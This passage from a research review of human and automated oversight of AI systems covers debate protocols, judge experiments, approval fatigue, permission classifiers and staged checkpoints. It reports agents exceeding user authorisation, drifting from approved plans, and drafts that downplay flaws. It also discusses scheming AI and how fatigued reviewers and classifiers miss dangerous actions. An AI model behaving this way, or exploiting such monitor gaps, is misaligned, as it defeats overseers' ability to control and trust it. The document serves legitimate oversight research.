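The proof also requires that each question have a yes-or-no answer, that there be a checkable argument for whichever answer is right, and that the judge answer the final small question correctly. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. The limit in the proof grows with the number of subclaims per split, and going from two to ten raises it about 80 million times, so in practice debaters would have to split a claim into a few parts at a time.

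The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error caused by the definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects the error. The result is purely theoretical, so we don't know whether AI systems trained this way would behave as it predicts.

### When the smallest question is still contested

Splitting an argument may produce a question that is short but still hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published in May 2026, raises this objection about research into whether an AI system is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. One subtask might be to judge the relevance of an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed AI model to that system. A reviewer may understand the experiment perfectly and still misjudge its relevance, and experts may disagree.

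Similarly, two debaters might agree on every figure in the agent's report and disagree only about whether a survey of 200 firms is good evidence of demand across an industry. The judge would then have much less to read, but would still have to use judgement to settle the question.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* accepts that splitting work is useful if each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole. How often this is true of difficult research is unknown. Developers may learn more by measuring how accurately judges answer the small questions that debates end in than by assuming that short questions are easy.

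Its other objection is that people become overconfident when they count correlated evidence as independent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is scheming, then reads ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the estimate should fall to about 0.02%. If they all rest on one shared assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, it should fall only to about 11%. A reader can make this mistake even if each paper's own claims are correct.

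AI-written research may make the problem worse. Copies of the same AI system have the same training and may make the same mistakes, and human reviewers share biases. Papers can also be connected as a group even when no two of them are connected, so checking them in pairs isn't enough.

Prover-estimator debate is a partial answer. Bob estimates how likely each combination of subclaims is, so he can state that ten papers would probably fail together. The protocol's definition of stability also allows for any pattern of correlation between the subclaims. But someone has to recognise the shared assumption, and large splits take so much computation because Bob has to represent every combination. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* mentions another possible tool, a Bayesian network, which maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. This makes the assumptions easier to inspect,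 but people still have to map the dependencies correctly.

### Experiments with human judges

Human experiments on debate have had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review them in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They report that in the first studies, short debates didn't help people answer questions about long passages, but debate did better in a later study where the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't.

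These studies often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. As Recchia and colleagues explain, the adviser is right only half the time by design, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. They also describe experiments in which stronger AI advisers made judges less accurate. If debate beats consultancy, it is therefore better than one persuasive adviser of unknown honesty, but it may not be better than an ordinary assistant that is usually right.

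Carro and colleagues ran new experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate was at most 600 words.

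| What participants did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Dealt with a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, with the group's answer decided by a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because accuracy would have risen to 50% if the debate had only made people guess again. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so 57.6% alone isn't clearly better than guessing. The people who went on to a group discussion provide further evidence against guessing, because they started near 50% and still improved. When Carro and colleagues pooled the two groups,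 61.3% of judgements after a debate were right, which is hard to explain by guessing.

Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Voting did better, as expected when people's mistakes are partly independent. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 65% of the time. The voting results reuse judgements from the other experiments, so they aren't separate evidence that debate works.

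Judges' confidence helped predict their accuracy here. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. A developer could use those judgements and send the rest to more judges.

The benefit didn't reliably hold when AI judges replaced people. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance.

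These experiments provide little evidence about small units of judgement, because the judges read an entire short debate and then answered the original question. In the theory, the judge rules on one disputed step. The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), who assessed claims about COVID-19, also had to rely on the debaters' arguments and couldn't open the sources, but the judge in the program example can check the installed version directly.

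Ought's participants judged single steps, but no opponent had chosen those steps as the weakest. In a direct test, researchers would plant an error in a 20,000-word report, have two AI systems argue until they disagreed about one passage, and show a judge only that passage and its sources. They could then count how often the debate reached the planted error and how often the judge recognised it.

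## Reviewing agents: approving actions, plans or results

By the time a judge reads an agent's finished report, or a debate about it, one of the agent's 200 actions may already have deleted a shared dataset or sent out a confidential file, and rejecting the report won't undo that. A supervisor therefore has to decide when to judge as well as what to judge. The table shows four options for a judge with 30 minutes.

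| What the judge reviews | Time available | What it can catch | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 200 actions | 9 seconds per action | A harmful action, before it happens | The judge approves out of habit, or a fault spans several actions |
| A plan, such as a 40-item outline | 45 seconds per item | A wrong goal or method, before the work starts | The agent departs from the plan |
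| The work so far, at five set stages | 6 minutes per stage | A bad choice, before later work depends on it | The damage happens between stages |
| The finished report | Enough to read 14 of the 40 sections | Faults in the result, including contradictions if the judge reads both sections | There is too much to read, and some actions can't be reversed |

### Nine seconds per action

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. People who see many such requests stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of its requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

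If 97% of requests are safe, even a perfect reviewer approves 97%, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran a test with known answers. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

People blocked the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. A classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow an action, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. People blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

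The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At those rates, if one of the agent's 200 actions were dangerous and equally likely to come at any point, the judge would catch it about 8% of the time. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline, because people who click quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth request.

Anthropic sells this product and used the results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and the published results don't include how often the testers blocked safe commands. Real users may be more careful, but a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

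Even a careful reviewer who judges one action at a time would miss the contradiction between sections 6 and 31, because writing either growth rate looks harmless by itself.

### Approving the plan

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of action requests. Users may read plans more carefully, but this difference is weak evidence that they do, because a plan contains more to object to. If users objected to each decision in a plan 3% of the time, independently, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 decisions.

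Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and checked the code afterwards. Many split tasks into pieces small enough to test separately, and one preferred to settle the design first because changing finished code was harder. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) had agents ask them about missing details, and had several agents plan the same task so that differences between the plans would reveal gaps.

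Approving a plan helps only if the agent follows it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent would do, and took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. But in the same interviews, one developer described agents that made an important technical decision and then, hours later, made a different one elsewhere in the project. Another said that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent started doing things nobody had asked for.

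Seventeen interviews can't show how often this happens, and twelve of the developers worked at the researchers' own company. But a plan approved before the first action could be a poor guide to the 150th action. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* kept the plan visible throughout instead of relying on the agent to remember it. A judge can also compare the finished report with the approved outline.

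### Checking at set stages

The best place for a checkpoint is probably just before a choice that much of the later work depends on. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this with AI systems that carried out entire social science studies. In one version, a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. The person made the first two decisions before seeing the final estimates, so an attractive result couldn't influence the choice of method. This version also used fixed code to prepare the data and calculate the results. The other version used the same AI model but had no human checkpoints, and the model wrote its own code for both steps.

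Three experts judged all 280 runs without being told which version had produced them. In the main experiment, with 200 runs on four datasets, 72% of the unsupervised runs had a critical failure, compared with 16% of the supervised ones. The gap was largest for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where the rates were 88% and 16%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that checkpoints help most with data the model has rarely seen, but the comparison between datasets is based on only 25 runs of each version per dataset.

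The scoring favours the supervised version. If the person at a checkpoint refused to approve a flawed study, the run counted as a success because the flaw had been contained. In one such run, the system studied the effect of rural health insurance on inflammation. A statistical test showed that the insured and comparison groups had followed different trends before the insurance began. Early drafts played this down, and a person eventually refused publication.

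Stopping that study was clearly useful, but it didn't produce a sound study. The experts found the causal method unconvincing in 35% of the 100 supervised runs, although only 16% counted as failures. So at least 19 runs had a weak method without counting as failures, presumably because someone refused to approve them. The supervised version reduced weak methods from 69% to 35%, a smaller improvement than the overall failure rates suggest. The experts could also tell which version had produced a record if it ended with a refusal, so they can't have been fully blinded.

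A further 80 runs separated the effect of the checkpoints from the effect of the fixed code:

| Share of runs that failed | Human checkpoints | No checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Adding only the checkpoints reduced failures by 25 percentage points, and adding only the fixed code reduced them by 35. Adding checkpoints to the fixed code reduced failures by only 15 more points, so the benefits of the two partly overlapped. Zhu and colleagues tentatively suggest instead that the two strengthen each other. With 20 runs in each group, either pattern could be due to chance.

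The experiment is decent evidence that a few well-placed decisions can stop bad work. It doesn't show how much attention those decisions need, because the researchers didn't measure how long people spent at each checkpoint.

### Reviewing only the result

Software teams have long reviewed finished work. A developer submits a pull request, a proposed change to a shared program, and a colleague reviews it before the team merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this process at a company whose chief technology officer asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

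Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without commenting | About 50% | About 50% |
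| An AI system reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers' capacity for detailed review seems to have stayed roughly fixed while the work grew. The share of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and because the total was also much larger, the number of unreviewed changes grew roughly ninefold.

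Despite this, developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage, because people undo only the faults they notice. Many of the earlier reviews may also have caught little. Half of all pull requests already got a silent approval before the increase, though a silent approval may follow a careful reading. The study covers one company with unlimited AI budgets, so other companies may have adapted differently.

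Evidence from open-source AI projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, typically by 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the paper weighted the data by contributor, so some prolific contributors may account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell.

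The evidence on review speed is mixed too. At the company, after adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agent-written pull requests were merged faster on average than human-written ones, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. Developers may give some agents simpler tasks, which would shorten review even if reviewers were equally careful.

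Using AI to help with review doesn't seem to solve the problem of volume. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but using AI for review wasn't associated with less difficulty handling the volume. Interviews suggested that people turned to AI because they already had too much to review.

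Corrections add to the reviewer's work. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review all the code again after each fix, because the agent might have changed something else. Rereading the agent's whole report after five rounds of corrections would take about seven hours. A list of changes would save much of that time, but it wouldn't show that a corrected growth rate in section 6 had made an unchanged calculation in section 31 wrong.

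### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" argues that when a machine takes over routine work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what the machine is doing. The operator must still step in when something unusual goes wrong, which is when skill and knowledge matter most.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer who mostly approves an agent's code would gradually become less able to tell when the code is wrong. Their position paper argues from existing research and reports no new experiment.

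Some parts of the argument have direct support. Studies of automation found that people accept wrong suggestions and become less vigilant, and developers say they understand code less well if they didn't write it. Passi co-wrote the interview study that supplies some of this evidence, so the two papers aren't fully independent. For lasting harm to thinking skills, Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who used AI to write essays, which is a different task from checking an agent's work.

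The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so a break might reverse it. Detecting a lasting loss of skill would take a test over months, with planted faults at the start and end. Practice at checking can also help, as it did for the crowdworkers who checked Gemini's sentences. Overseeing agents may therefore harm people's skill less if they regularly check evidence themselves than if they only click "approve".

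Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve plans because the explanations sound fluent. If a developer treats those approvals as signs of success and trains on them, the agent learns to write confident, easily skimmed explanations. These discourage scrutiny, so reviewers approve more bad plans.

Nobody has measured the whole loop, but approvals from tired reviewers seem to carry very little information. In Anthropic's experiment, people approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% later. If they approve 97% of safe commands throughout, an early approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by 0.97/0.83, or about 1.17, and a late approval by only about 1.02.

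The loop also requires approval to depend on something the agent can produce, such as a reassuring summary. Wen and colleagues' results make that plausible, but their experiment didn't involve tired reviewers or approvals given to deployed agents.

The paper answers several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people evaluate the documents a search engine returns, whereas with an agent they are asked to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Mitchell and colleagues also expect agents to change faster than people can adapt. These are reasons why adaptation may be harder, but they don't show that it will fail.

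The paper argues that better explanations and activity logs are necessary but would not solve the problem, because a tired person may not read an explanation, explanations can be wrong, and no interface fixes an unreasonable workload. This seems right, especially since confident reasoning made some judges less accurate when they assessed Gemini's sentences.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI systems won't need human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes progress nobody has demonstrated, and that training on human preferences can't replace oversight when the preferences come from people who have stopped checking. Their reply is a strong argument against relying on approvals alone, but a weaker one against relying on automated checks, which can be tested on known faults and aren't affected by fatigue.

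### Saving attention for consequential steps

One way to reduce the reviewer's load is to ask for a decision only when an action could do serious damage. Anthropic describes an auto mode that sorts actions into three tiers. It automatically allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. A classifier checks everything else, including commands that delete data or send it elsewhere. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks a person.

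The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decisions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, or about one action in a run of 200. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded what the user had authorised. Usually it identified the danger but misclassified the action as authorised. Anthropic says that the classifier could make oversight worse for someone who carefully checks every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

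Suppose 150 of the agent's 200 actions only search or read, 44 edit files that the judge can restore, and six delete data, spend money or send something out. Reviewing those six for a minute each takes six minutes and leaves 24 for the plan and the main claims. But an action that does no harm to the computer can still ruin the report. Opening an unreliable dataset changes no files, but every later section may depend on that data. The judge should also approve the choice of main data and method, as the people in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did.

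Zhu and colleagues offer a formula for the share of a reviewer's effort that should go to a checkpoint for one stage, with the rest going to general oversight:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{1}{\psi_A}\log\left(\frac{\chi\, n\, \psi_A}{\psi_Z}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of candidate outputs the AI system produces at that stage, and $\chi$ is higher when their quality varies less. $\psi_A$ and $\psi_Z$ measure how productive effort is at the checkpoint and in general oversight. If $\chi$ is 2 and both productivities are 4, the share is 58% with five candidates and 75% with ten. When the fraction in brackets is 1 or less, the stage needs no checkpoint. The formula follows from assuming that the burden of coordinating the work grows in proportion to $n$. Their experiment didn't measure any of these quantities, so a developer can't use it to decide how to divide a real reviewer's time.

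Mitchell and colleagues list other ways to keep reviewers attentive. Reviewers can write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, judge related actions as a batch, take enforced breaks, or regularly do the underlying work without AI. An employer can plant known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention, and avoid assigning approvals to anyone who benefits from granting them. Many of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues don't test them together on agents. Monitoring reviewers also has a drawback, since an employer could use the records to judge their performance.

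He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity alongside output. A company would set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and track the code nobody has read. Without a rule for which changes can skip review, the busiest reviewers decide case by case.

### What the UK AI Security Institute wants to find out

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats these limits as a central problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names five bottlenecks in human supervision: people's judgements are biased and depend on context, their values differ, their limited attention restricts how much they can review, they struggle to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and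 they often lack the expertise to verify an answer.

Before paying for more review time, a developer should find out which bottleneck is causing the errors, because it mainly eases the shortage of attention. In the workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues also ask what human feedback measures.

AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda proposes experiments on these concerns, to test whether giving more weight to confident judges improves training, whether discussion helps, and whether spending more time on each judgement is worth having fewer labels. It also calls for testing prover-estimator debate with human participants.

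For agents, AISI wants trials of people who audit suspicious activity, often in code they have never seen. It warns that nearly everything an auditor sees will be fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for a rare failure. A filter could help. If one of 200 actions is dangerous and the filter sends the auditor only that action and four others, the share of dangerous actions the auditor sees rises from 0.5% to 20%. Anthropic's experiment compared people with a classifier, so it doesn't show how well people do after such filtering. To find out, researchers could give one group all 200 actions and another group the filtered five, plant the same dangerous action in both sets, and compare how often each group blocks the dangerous action and how often it blocks safe ones.
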